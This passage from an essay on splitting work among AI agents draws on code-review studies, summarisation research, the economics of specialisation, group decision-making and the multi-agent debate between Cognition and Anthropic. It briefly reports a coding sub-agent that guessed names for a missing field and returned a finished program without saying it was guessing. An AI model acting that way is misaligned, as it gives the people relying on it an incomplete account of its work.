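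More context sometimes made the reviews worse. When Sun and colleagues added a third kind of context, the definitions and uses of names elsewhere in the program, the success rate fell to 24.87%. In one program, the model had reported that "http" should have been "tls", probably because similar code nearby showed the right pattern, but it no longer did so with the extra material. Combining comments from a review with context and a review without it gave the best success rate, 28.00%.

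A diff doesn't show how serious some problems are. A program that sends the database one request per customer may run fine with twenty customers and be unusable with a million. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found that four of five models caught none of the performance bugs in their test, and the fifth caught 4.5%. They attribute this to the diffs, which show neither the amount of data nor how the program runs. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether supplying those facts would help. One of the three researchers works for a company that sells code reviews, and every model used that company's prompt.

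### Reviewers who have the context and still miss what matters

Missing context is an unlikely explanation for the best-known result on trivial findings. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developers started from a draft by GPT-4, which had received the program's code. Another third started from nothing. (The rest started from a draft that listed every planted problem.)

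Developers with a GPT-4 draft reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who started from nothing, but both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the additional ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. In one program, GPT-4 missed a plain error in the code it had been given, where a conversion to base 16 actually used base 8.

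The drafts also narrowed the developers' attention. Developers who received a draft kept 89% of GPT-4's findings and mostly looked at the places it flagged, so together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers without a draft. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI review only after the person has finished. GPT-4 is now very old, and it was prompted for a detailed review with no mention of importance, so the trivial findings may be due to the model, the prompt or both.

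Newer agents do much better at ranking. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The agents could search the whole project. Claude Opus 5 included the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases.

Across the agents, 89% of the bugs they found were among their top three findings, partly because most agents listed only two to four. The results for Claude Opus 5 with a prompt that asked for a comprehensive list are a better test of how well an agent ranks its findings. On bugs that people had caught before the change was accepted, it listed 9.26 findings on average, and 55% of the bugs in its top ten were in first place. A random order would have put about 11% there.

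This is good evidence against any general claim that models can't rank problems. But Yang and colleagues used newer models than Sun and colleagues, gave them access to the whole project and looked for confirmed bugs instead of reviewers' comments, so the evidence doesn't show why they got a better result.

The agents had access to the project but did not always understand it. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They did worse when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked. Similarly, a model asked about a lung nodule may miss a collapsed lung. In one case, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

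Missing knowledge probably still played a part. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Agents did considerably worse on 800 further changes from two large company projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference in visibility explained only a fifth of the drop in performance.

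Yang and colleagues also compared ways of organising the review. The table gives the share of bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol placed among its top five findings, with the cost per review in brackets:

| Method | Bugs caught before acceptance | Bugs caught after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 65.6% ($1.50) | 49.0% ($2.03) |
| One agent, comprehensive list | 71.3% ($1.36) | 54.0% ($1.81) |
| Five full reviews, then merged | 70.4% ($8.07) | 53.6% ($11.47) |
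| Sub-agents with separate directions | 61.9% ($5.24) | 55.0% ($7.63) |

Splitting the review among sub-agents helped with one group of bugs but hurt with the other, at more than three times the cost of a single agent. The comprehensive prompt helped with both and cost slightly less. With this prompt, the agent writes down more problems first and ranks them afterwards, which is like removing the limit of three in the ten-reviewer example. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote long lists, gained almost nothing from this prompt.

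Prompts can also lead a reviewer to report faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a requirement and a complete function and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The function and the requirement were the same under every prompt, so missing context can't explain the change.

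### Useful comments in a review that misses the bug

An orchestrator who reads comments one at a time can easily overrate a review. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 changes with one known defect each. Judged individually, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found the known defect in only 8.1% of the changes. Constructive suggestions about style counted as useful. Google doesn't disclose which model the product uses or how it works, so the low detection rate could be due to the model, the prompt or the context.

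GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each found about a third of the defects when they criticised and revised their own reviews, although GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 points lower. A high share of useful comments is therefore weak evidence that a review caught the problem that mattered most. Pereira and colleagues tried the extra round of self-criticism on four models, and all four found more defects with it.

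A second pass that only removes comments has a different effect. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which one model lists possible issues and another scores each from 0 to 10. The system drops low-scoring issues and applies some handwritten rules. In Meta's test, this raised precision, the share of reported issues that matched the answer key, from 13% to 78%. Recall, the share of issues in the key that the system found, fell from 9% to 1%.

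The test had about 80 diffs with two to four agreed issues each, so 1% is only about two to four issues. Meta accepted this tradeoff because its developers cared more about valid comments than complete reviews. That is sensible for a tool that supplements human reviewers, but it would be a poor choice for the orchestrator with the bad chapter, because a filter, like a ranking pass, can't restore a problem the first reader left out.

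### Summaries built from summaries

Summarising a book in pieces poses the same difficulty, because whoever summarises chapter 2 has to decide what matters before knowing how the story ends. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until a single summary remained. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but many read like lists of events.

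Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of what came earlier, but it couldn't look ahead. They point out that in a mystery, a detail may become important only much later. For example, a muddy boot in chapter 2 may seem unimportant until chapter 30, but by then it is missing from the summary of chapter 2. Narrow context also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal.

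*BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for a model to summarise a book in sections. The model could summarise each section separately and merge the results, or keep one running summary and update it after each section. Merging gave more coherent summaries, while updating kept more detail. A running summary gives the model the earlier events, but the model still has to judge how much each new event matters without seeing what follows.

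In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) let the model consult passages from the original text as it merged the summaries. On legal documents and stories, this worked better for the Llama 3.1 models than ordinary merging or reading the whole document at once. Those models are now old, and many current ones can take in an entire novel, so the comparison with reading the whole text needs repeating.

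Rereading the original can correct a summary that has drifted from it. But this restores the muddy boot only if the summariser selects that passage, and a summariser working from chapter 2 alone has no more reason to select it than the first one had. Someone who knows the ending would have to reread the early chapters and look for what pointed to the murderer.

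## What human specialisation shows, and where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the evidence about dividing work into very small tasks comes from human workers, and some of it should carry over to AI agents. But a person in a narrow job gets faster with practice, gets bored and picks up knowledge from colleagues. A language model may do none of these, so a finding about people applies to AI agents only if its cause is also present in them.

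### Smith's pins and nails

In *Of The Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith described a workshop where ten men could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought an untrained man working alone could not make 20 in a day, which implies a gain of at least 240 times. Smith gave three reasons. The men became quick at their own operations, they lost no time changing from one kind of work to another, and a man who thinks about one simple operation all day is likely to find an easier way to do it, perhaps with a machine.

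Adam Smith's pin factory comparison exaggerates the effect of dividing the work, because the ten men were trained and the man on his own was not. His figures for nails are more helpful. A blacksmith who had never made nails could produce 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them occasionally rarely managed more than 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made over 2,300 each. They were about ten times as fast as the beginner, even though each boy still made the whole nail, working the bellows, heating the iron and forging every part himself. Much of the benefit of specialisation can therefore come from practising one product, even when each worker's task is fairly large.

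In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith argued that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem, and usually becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible" for a person to be. Smith thought such a man could not judge many ordinary matters in his own life, let alone the interests of his country.

This seems to conflict with Book I, where Smith says that narrow attention leads to inventions. His example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string to the handle so that the engine would do it for him and he could go and play. The story is probably a legend, but it suggests how both claims could be true, because the boy improved his own operation without needing to know what the engine was for.

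Smith did not claim that dividing the work made the pins worse. A man who straightens wire can see whether it is straight without knowing who will buy the pin. The checker of claim 12 in the bus report has to know which town is buying the buses to judge whether an annual saving of £15,000 is right.

### How far specialisation should go

Smith believed that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. The economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. In their model, a team of n people shares a set of tasks equally, and the product needs every task. Net output per worker is

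y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is what each worker produces before coordination costs, H is general knowledge, and C is the cost of coordination per worker. B rises with n because people in a larger team each practise a narrower set of tasks. C rises too, because there are more specialists to coordinate. The best team size is where

Bₙ = Cₙ

meaning that a slightly larger team would add as much to coordination costs per worker as to output per worker. Below that size it pays to specialise further, and above it the extra coordination costs more than the practice is worth.

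Becker and Murphy also give a specific version, y = AH^γ n^θ − λn^β. A is the level of technology, λ sets how expensive coordination is, and θ and β set how quickly the benefit and the cost grow with the team, with β larger than θ. Solving for the best team size gives

best n = (θAH^γ / βλ)^(1/(β − θ))

Suppose AH^γ is 8, θ is ½ and β is 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the answer can be:

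| Team size | Net output per worker when λ = 1 | Net output per worker when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 64 | 0 | −64 |

If the output lost to coordinating a team of any given size doubles, the best team shrinks from 16 people to 4. A manager who copied the team of 16 from a workplace where coordination is easier would have no output left. More knowledge makes the best team larger. Doubling AH^γ to 16 while λ stays at 1 raises the best size from 16 people to 64.

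Their example of children's doctors shows why narrower specialisation requires more coordination. A paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists. Somebody has to understand the whole case before anyone can assign parts of it. Doctors do specialise in childhood cancer and liver disease, where diagnosis and treatment take so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it. Historians study long periods because someone who covered only a few years would constantly need to consult specialists in the years on either side.

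Becker and Murphy's model assumes that all tasks are equally hard and equally connected, so it can't show where to divide a job. It also assumes that teams end up at the best size. Becker and Murphy think this is roughly true in competitive markets, but psychologists have found reasons to doubt it.

### Planners forget to join the pieces

In *Coordination neglect*, Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argue that people who organise work think mostly about dividing it and too little about combining the results. These organisers also tend to invest in one excellent specialised component even when its value depends on the others. Communication could solve some of these problems, but people who know something well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and specialists have particular trouble explaining themselves to specialists in other fields.

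In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) tested part of this idea by asking 267 business students, in teams of two or four, to copy a 50-piece LEGO figure. Team members could look at the model only while they were planning, one person at a time, so they had to tell each other what they had seen. A team of two has one line of communication, while a team of four has six. The larger teams used more person-minutes of labour in total.

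Another 178 students, who were paid for accuracy, estimated how many person-minutes a team would need. They expected teams of four to use more labour than teams of two but underestimated the difference, so they were more over-optimistic about the larger teams. This result only just passed a one-tailed test and would have failed the stricter two-tailed test at the usual 5% level. It is more believable because Staats and colleagues found the same pattern in a second laboratory experiment and in a software company's records. Planners can therefore allow too little time for joining the work even when they know it takes time.

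### What people gain from knowing the purpose

Fine division can also make people care less about the work. Hackman and Oldham's *job characteristics model*, a standard theory in organisational psychology, rates jobs on five features, two of which fine division tends to reduce. VIVA Pressbooks' *Job Design* defines *task identity* as the degree to which a person completes an identifiable piece of work from start to finish. Designing an entire website has more task identity than designing parts of one. *Task significance* is how much the job affects other people's work, health or well-being. Even when a small task matters to others, the worker may not be able to see that it does.

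The other features are variety of skills, autonomy (freedom to decide how to do the work) and feedback. The model combines them into one score:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose a programmer who builds whole features rates her job 5 for variety, 6 for identity, 4 for significance, and 5 each for autonomy and feedback, on a scale from 1 to 7. The job's score is 125. If her manager divides the work and identity falls to 3, the score drops to 100. If the manager also dictates how to do each piece and autonomy falls to 3, it drops to 60. According to the model, small tasks harm motivation most when workers also lose the choice of how to do them.

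*Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies of almost 220,000 workers. People with simpler tasks generally had lower performance ratings and were less satisfied, according to *Working hard or hardly working?*, a Florida State University article about the research. Social features of the job, which concern relations with other people, explained a further 9% of the variation in rated performance and 17% of the variation in job satisfaction, beyond what motivating features explained. These findings are mostly correlations, and managers may give the simplest tasks to the people they already rate lowest.

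Experiments give better evidence about purpose. The psychologist Adam Grant reports three in *The significance of task significance* (2008), two of them on people who telephoned to raise money. Callers who learned how their work helped others improved relative to both two other groups and their own earlier results. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) add that control groups in this line of research did not change significantly. But knowing whom the money helps gives a caller little information about how to make a better call, so these experiments probably show that purpose makes people try harder, not that it helps them judge their work.

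Knowing the purpose of their work seems to have led one wartime group both to work harder and to find better methods. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled young recruits at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines during the Second World War without knowing what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began to work at night and invent better methods. The group had taken nine months to solve three problems, but it now solved nine in three months, about nine times the rate.

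Feynman's story is weak evidence that knowing the purpose of the work improved the group's output. He took charge of the group at about the same time, and its members were gaining experience. They also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colours, which alone could explain a good part of the gain. They might never have looked for such a method without knowing the purpose, but there was no comparison group that hadn't been told.

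### Small tasks in crowd work and programming

Cheng and colleagues' experiment is still among the best evidence for microtasks, although it used tasks that could be divided cleanly. Participants made fewer mistakes on the small tasks and seemed less affected by interruptions, probably because they had less to remember.

Websites are different, because a change to one part often requires changes elsewhere. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied 22 online workers in six teams that had to do web development by following a fixed series of tasks. The plan helped them coordinate, but it often kept them from adapting when the work didn't go as the planner had expected. These were case studies, so they can't show how much better a team with a freer plan would have done.

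*Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Japanese telecommunications company NTT tried using small tasks to develop a web application for closing its accounts. A software engineer divided part of the application into 50 tasks, which averaged 58 lines of code. Six employees from other projects worked on these tasks when they had time to spare. The application was ready for its users to test after seven weeks, and the company's own tests found only a few minor defects.

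The project succeeded, but the engineer did not divide the hardest parts. The six employees wrote 36% of the code, while he wrote the parts that required more knowledge of the data and the system. He also spent about 40 hours turning the design into specifications and small tasks, or 48 minutes per task. The employees said that a typical task in the server part of the program took them 20 to 60 minutes, including the time to understand it. Some of those 40 hours would have been necessary however NTT organised the project, but describing a task still seems to have taken about as long as doing it, and the engineer could have done the tasks faster than the employees did. The division made sense because NTT was short of engineers and the six employees had time to spare.

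Some pieces worked separately but conflicted with each other. One employee wrote a test that called a function without any input, and the test passed. A second employee then followed another specification, which required input, and the first test failed. Neither made a mistake on the task as written. The failed test exposed the conflict, but if two paragraphs in a report contradicted each other, there would be no failed test to reveal it. Saito and colleagues also found that the employees had trouble staying motivated. Two said they didn't feel part of the project, and another felt no need to do a task because he assumed someone else would.

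*Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2021) describes a much finer division of work. Nine programmers built a small to-do list service through 350 microtasks, with a median time under five minutes. They wrote 13 functions, at about 27 microtasks each, and correctly implemented 27 of the 34 required behaviours. In earlier systems of this kind, one person might write a function while another wrote its tests, and the two could read the same description differently. Aghayi and colleagues avoided that conflict by having one programmer write both the code and the test for each behaviour. Neither project had a comparison group that built the same program in larger pieces, so they show that fine division can work for simple programs, but not that it works better.

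### Radiologists and the gorilla

In all these projects, workers could have used more context. The gorilla experiment mentioned earlier, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), shows that people can also miss something right in front of them. The gorilla was in the last of five scans and 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the 24 radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Twenty did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

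The gorilla experiment may exaggerate how often radiologists miss a real disease, because nobody expects to see a gorilla in a lung. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a more realistic test in which 50 radiologists searched scans for nodules. One scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists missed the breast mass and 15 missed the swollen nodes. The breast mass was outside the chest wall, where they had less reason to look.

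Hults and colleagues doubt that many medical studies of this kind measure *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible and unexpected while attending to something else. Radiologists, for example, know that scans can show other diseases, so they may be dividing their attention on purpose. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it affects the remedy. More conscientious or vigilant people are better at finding things they know might be there. But general cognitive ability barely predicts who will notice something completely unexpected, so employers can't prevent those misses by hiring cleverer people. It may be more useful to have a second person read the scan with a different question in mind.

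A narrow question also has clear benefits. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, specialists read brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Routine readings found lesions in 65% of the patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 93% of the patients, on average.

The same tool can help people do a narrow task and make them more likely to miss other problems. In one study, 32 surgeons and trainees steered an instrument through a model of a head, some with outlines of the anatomy laid over the camera picture. Those with outlines steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without outlines. Measuring only steering accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

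### Where AI workers differ

The most important difference is that a language model doesn't normally improve with practice, the main source of Smith's gain. Its internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, so its thousandth fact-check is no better than its first unless someone gives it notes from the earlier ones. In Becker and Murphy's model, B would then no longer rise with n. They point out that a team of one is best in that case, as long as coordination costs rise with team size. The pin factory is therefore a poor argument for dividing AI work, which has to be justified by other benefits, such as speed from working in parallel, shorter context windows and results that are easier to check.

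A developer can still train a model for one narrow job, as Magomere and colleagues did for splitting answers into claims. This restores some of the advantage of practice, and every copy of the model has it from the start.

Human specialists also know little about other fields, because they spent their time learning their own. Becker and Murphy observe that economists and lawyers coordinate more easily when some people train as both. A general language model can already draw on a good deal of economics and law. An AI agent with a narrow task usually lacks more specific information, such as the mileage of the town's buses or the name "file_data" in the contract-review tool. The orchestrator can supply such a fact in one line of the brief, if it recognises that the worker needs it.

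The research on motivation applies least to AI. There is no good reason to think that an agent checks its fortieth claim carelessly because it feels left out of the project, or that a lifetime of dull work wears down its understanding, as Smith feared for human workers. But AI workers still need to know the purpose of their work, because purpose also provides information. At Los Alamos, this effect was mixed up with motivation. "The council will use this figure to decide whether to buy buses for this town" gives a checker a reason to compare the mileage, whether or not the checker cares about buses. A statement of purpose for an AI worker should be judged by what it lets the worker infer, and an inspiring sentence that adds no information probably won't help.

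People and models may also respond differently to a bad brief. When NTT's employees found a specification unclear, they asked the engineer or skipped the task, which gave him a chance to learn that something was wrong. The coding sub-agent that Srivastava and colleagues describe guessed three names for the missing field and returned a finished program. An orchestrator therefore has much less reason than a manager of people to treat a lack of complaints as reassuring. Designers can let sub-agents ask questions, but this helps only if an agent recognises that it is guessing.

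Some coordination costs are lower with AI agents. Becker and Murphy's coordination cost, C, includes the cost of people doing less because they receive a smaller share of what a larger team earns. Agents can cut corners, but not for that reason. Smith thought farms could not divide labour as finely as workshops because ploughing and reaping happen in different seasons, so nobody could do only one of them all year. An agent can exist for a two-minute task and cost nothing afterwards. This removes an obstacle to very fine division, but also a useful check on it, since an employer who has to find and pay 50 people will think harder about whether the job needs them.

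AI agents start with less context than experienced workers, but they can take in another agent's work much faster. NTT's employees each spent about two and a half hours joining the project, and four of the six said they needed to communicate only at that stage or during their first tasks. They carried what they had learned from one piece to the next, including things that nobody had written down. A new sub-agent has none of this knowledge unless it is in the brief. But an agent can read the complete record of another agent's work in a few seconds, and no person can absorb a colleague's entire experience that quickly. In Liu's experiment, agents that received the complete record did as well as one agent that had worked through all eight rounds. For many jobs, this is a better handoff than people can make, although the record contains only what the earlier agent saw and wrote, and a long one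 brings the attention tax.

Narrow attention looks similar from the outside in people and models. The models Shin tested often left out a dangerous finding when asked about a nodule, as the radiologists did with the breast mass. But Shin found very large differences between models, whereas cleverer people don't reliably notice more unexpected things, so choosing another model may help more than choosing another radiologist. The omission may also have a simpler explanation in a model, which might have identified the finding but left it out because the request was about something else. In Shin's test, a second reading with a broader question brought out the finding. This takes a model seconds, while a hospital needs another radiologist's time.

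Hiring more people still has one advantage over running more copies of a model, because two radiologists trained in different hospitals may miss different things, while copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

Using AI also does not remove the planner's tendency to overlook the work of combining results. A person who approves a plan for ten agents can underestimate that work just as Staats and colleagues' students did, and the low price of each agent may make this more likely. An AI orchestrator might make the same error. Anthropic's early agents, which started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, suggest that this is possible. The LEGO experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask a model to estimate the total tokens that teams of two and four agents will use on a job, including combining their results, and then run both teams.

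## Deciding whether to divide a job, and where to cut it

It is better to cut a job where the workers on each side need to know least about each other's decisions than at an existing boundary, such as one between two departments or two chapters. People who plan a job tend to choose the existing boundary. To find the better place, the orchestrator has to list the decisions, and the list may also show that the job has no good place to cut.

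### Counting what a cut severs

The orchestrator first lists every decision the job requires. It then checks each pair for a *dependency*, meaning that a different answer to one would change the answer to the other. It looks for a way to divide the job that separates few dependent decisions, and gives any group of decisions that constrain one another to a single worker.

Suppose a town wants a plan for its electric buses, and the plan involves seven decisions:

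| | Decision | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routes | none of the others |
| 2 | Battery size | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Charger locations | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Timetable | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Fares | 1 |
| 6 | Discounts | 5 |
| 7 | Ticket machines | 5, 6 |

There are 11 dependencies. Battery size, for example, depends on how long the routes are, where the buses can charge and how much time the timetable leaves for charging.

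The town could divide the work by department. Purchasing would choose the batteries, charger locations and ticket machines, and operations would choose the routes, timetable, fares and discounts. Six dependencies would then run between the two departments. Battery size depends on the routes and the timetable, the charger locations depend on the routes, the timetable depends on the charger locations, and the ticket machines depend on the fares and the discounts.

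If the town instead gives decisions 1 to 4 to one worker and decisions 5 to 7 to another, it cuts only one dependency, that of the fares on the routes.

The direction of the dependencies matters as well as their number. When the job is divided by department, operations can't write the timetable until purchasing has placed the chargers. Purchasing can't place the chargers until it has chosen a battery, and it needs the timetable to choose one. Neither department can finish first, so they have to keep exchanging drafts. With the other division, the worker on tickets waits for the list of routes and then needs nothing more.

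The orchestrator could also separate the routes from the other three decisions about running the buses. This cuts three more dependencies, but all three are dependencies on the routes, so someone can settle the routes first and copy them into the next brief. Batteries, chargers and the timetable should stay together because they depend on one another in a loop. Fares, discounts and ticket machines form a chain. If three workers took one each, the second and third would have to wait for the one before, so the division would save no time.

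A count like this is only a rough guide. It gives a dependency that could ruin the plan the same weight as one that might change a bus stop. It also takes many questions, since seven decisions make 42 ordered pairs and twenty make 380, so planners will skip some. Planners also tend to neglect coordination, so the count is best read as a minimum. The council's orchestrator, for example, missed the link between the saving and the mileage in the bus report.

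### Near-decomposability and information hiding

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. He gave the example of a building whose rooms are fairly well insulated from one another, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. For a few hours, an engineer can study one room and ignore the rest. After that, the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperatures.

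This helps explain when a short handoff note is enough. The worker on tickets needs only the result of the other half of the plan, the list of routes. The worker choosing a battery needs to know how long each bus stands at each charger and may need to ask for changes, so a summary would leave out too much.

Simon also argued that stable parts protect finished work. In his parable, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts, and whatever they are assembling falls apart when the telephone rings. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Similarly, an AI agent that crashes at step 900 without having saved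 its work has to start again. But a single agent can save its work at intervals, so this is a reason to build in stopping points, not necessarily to use more agents.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas showed how much the choice of cut can matter by dividing one small program in two ways. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints every rotation in alphabetical order. Given the line "buses need chargers", it prints "buses need chargers", "chargers buses need" and "need chargers buses".

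The obvious way to divide the program into *modules*, parts that programmers can write separately, is to follow the order of the work. One module reads the lines, a second rotates them, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, only the storage module depends on how the computer stores a line. The other modules can get a particular character from it, and their programmers don't need to know where that character is stored. Parnas called this *information hiding*.

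He then asked how many modules a programmer would have to rewrite if a decision changed. If the lines no longer all fit in main memory, the programmer would have to change every module in the first version but only one in the second. Changing how the rotations were recorded would affect three modules in the first and one in the second. Only a new input format would be equally easy to handle in both.

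Parnas therefore advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside a single module. The town's division by department resembles his first version, because it groups decisions by the kind of work they involve. His advice also helps when counting dependencies, because dependencies on decisions that are still open cause more trouble. Many workers can depend on the routes without much trouble once the routes are final, but every change to an open decision may force another worker to start over.

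Hiding information can make a system less efficient. Parnas noted that his second version could run more slowly because its modules call each other so often. An AI worker that has to ask another agent for each fact uses time and tokens on every question, so its brief should include any fact it will certainly need.

### When the answer needs facts from several workers

Sometimes the orchestrator can divide the search for facts but not the decision that uses them. Suppose three workers each research the same two bus suppliers. Supplier A has six advantages, of which each worker finds a different two, while supplier B has three advantages and every worker finds all three. Each worker knows more advantages of B than of A, so all three recommend B. The orchestrator follows their recommendation, although the combined facts favour A by six to three.

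In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Other groups had the same facts between them, but each member had seen only some of the best candidate's strengths, an arrangement psychologists call a *hidden profile*. Of these groups, 24% chose the best candidate when the members' partial facts all favoured the same weaker candidate, and 12% did when the facts favoured different weaker candidates.

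The students were free to tell each other everything they knew, but a fact known to everyone is more likely to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, a group of n people who all know it will hear it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group hears a fact they all know 76% of the time and a fact only one of them knows 30% of the time. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012), a later review of 65 studies, found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members each had all the facts.

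Groups of language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 15 models 65 tasks of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. A single agent with all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups that had to pool the same facts were correct 30.1% of the time. The agents tended to settle on the answer that their shared facts supported before any of them had mentioned the other facts. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of this gap should be measured again.

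*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses a simpler arrangement that shows why better reasoning alone can't always close the gap. One agent knows an error code. Another has a manual that gives a yes or no answer for each of 16 or 64 codes, and half the answers are yes. Alone, each agent can only say that "yes" has a 50% chance of being right, and averaging their estimates still gives 50%, however well they reason. If the first agent sends the code, the second can look up the answer.

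An orchestrator comparing suppliers should ask the workers for the facts they found and have one worker make the choice, because collecting only their recommendations loses the information that would have changed the result. Each worker still has to decide which facts to send, which is easier if it knows what the choice is about.

### Cognition and Anthropic on using several agents

In June 2025, two AI companies published advice that seemed contradictory. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for using a single agent in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In his example, an orchestrator divides the work of copying *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. One sub-agent makes a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and another makes a bird that doesn't match the background or move as it should. Giving both sub-agents the original request would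 help, but the bird and the background could still clash in style because neither sub-agent can see what the other is doing.

Yan argued that every action involves unwritten decisions, and that the result goes wrong when those decisions conflict. He therefore wanted agents to share the full record of their work as well as their messages. The simplest way to do this is to have one agent do the whole job in sequence. For jobs that don't fit in one context window, he suggested using a separate model to condense the history, but warned that this is hard to get right. He didn't rule out agents working together in future, but he thought the agents of 2025 were much worse than people at resolving such conflicts by talking.

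In its account of its research system, Anthropic argued, by contrast, that research suits a group of agents because nobody can plan all the steps in advance, and separate agents can follow several leads at once. In the company's internal test of research tasks, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone.

Part of that advantage may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for obscure information on the web. A group of agents can use many more tokens than fit in a single context window. The 90.2% result therefore doesn't show that a group would beat a single agent that could use as many tokens.

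The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic said that several agents are a poor choice when they all need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on one another, and it included most programming, which was Yan's main subject. Agents writing parts of one game constantly make decisions that the others have to follow, while agents searching for the board members of different companies don't need to make any.

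Later work from both companies fits this distinction. In October 2025, Cognition introduced SWE-grep, a pair of small models that search a program's files for the main agent, so it too delegated some reading. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 guidance recommends several agents where separate contexts have a clear benefit. They do when an agent needs protection from irrelevant material, when work can run in parallel, or when agents need different tools or instructions.

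People still disagree about how to handle a job that mixes reading and writing. Yan would advise keeping it whole until there is a strong reason to divide it. That seems the safer starting point for most jobs, because it is often easier to see that a single agent has covered too little than to see that two finished pieces conflict.

### Why one agent with all the information should win

There is also a mathematical argument for using one agent, from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents write from that context. The *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, gives

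I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

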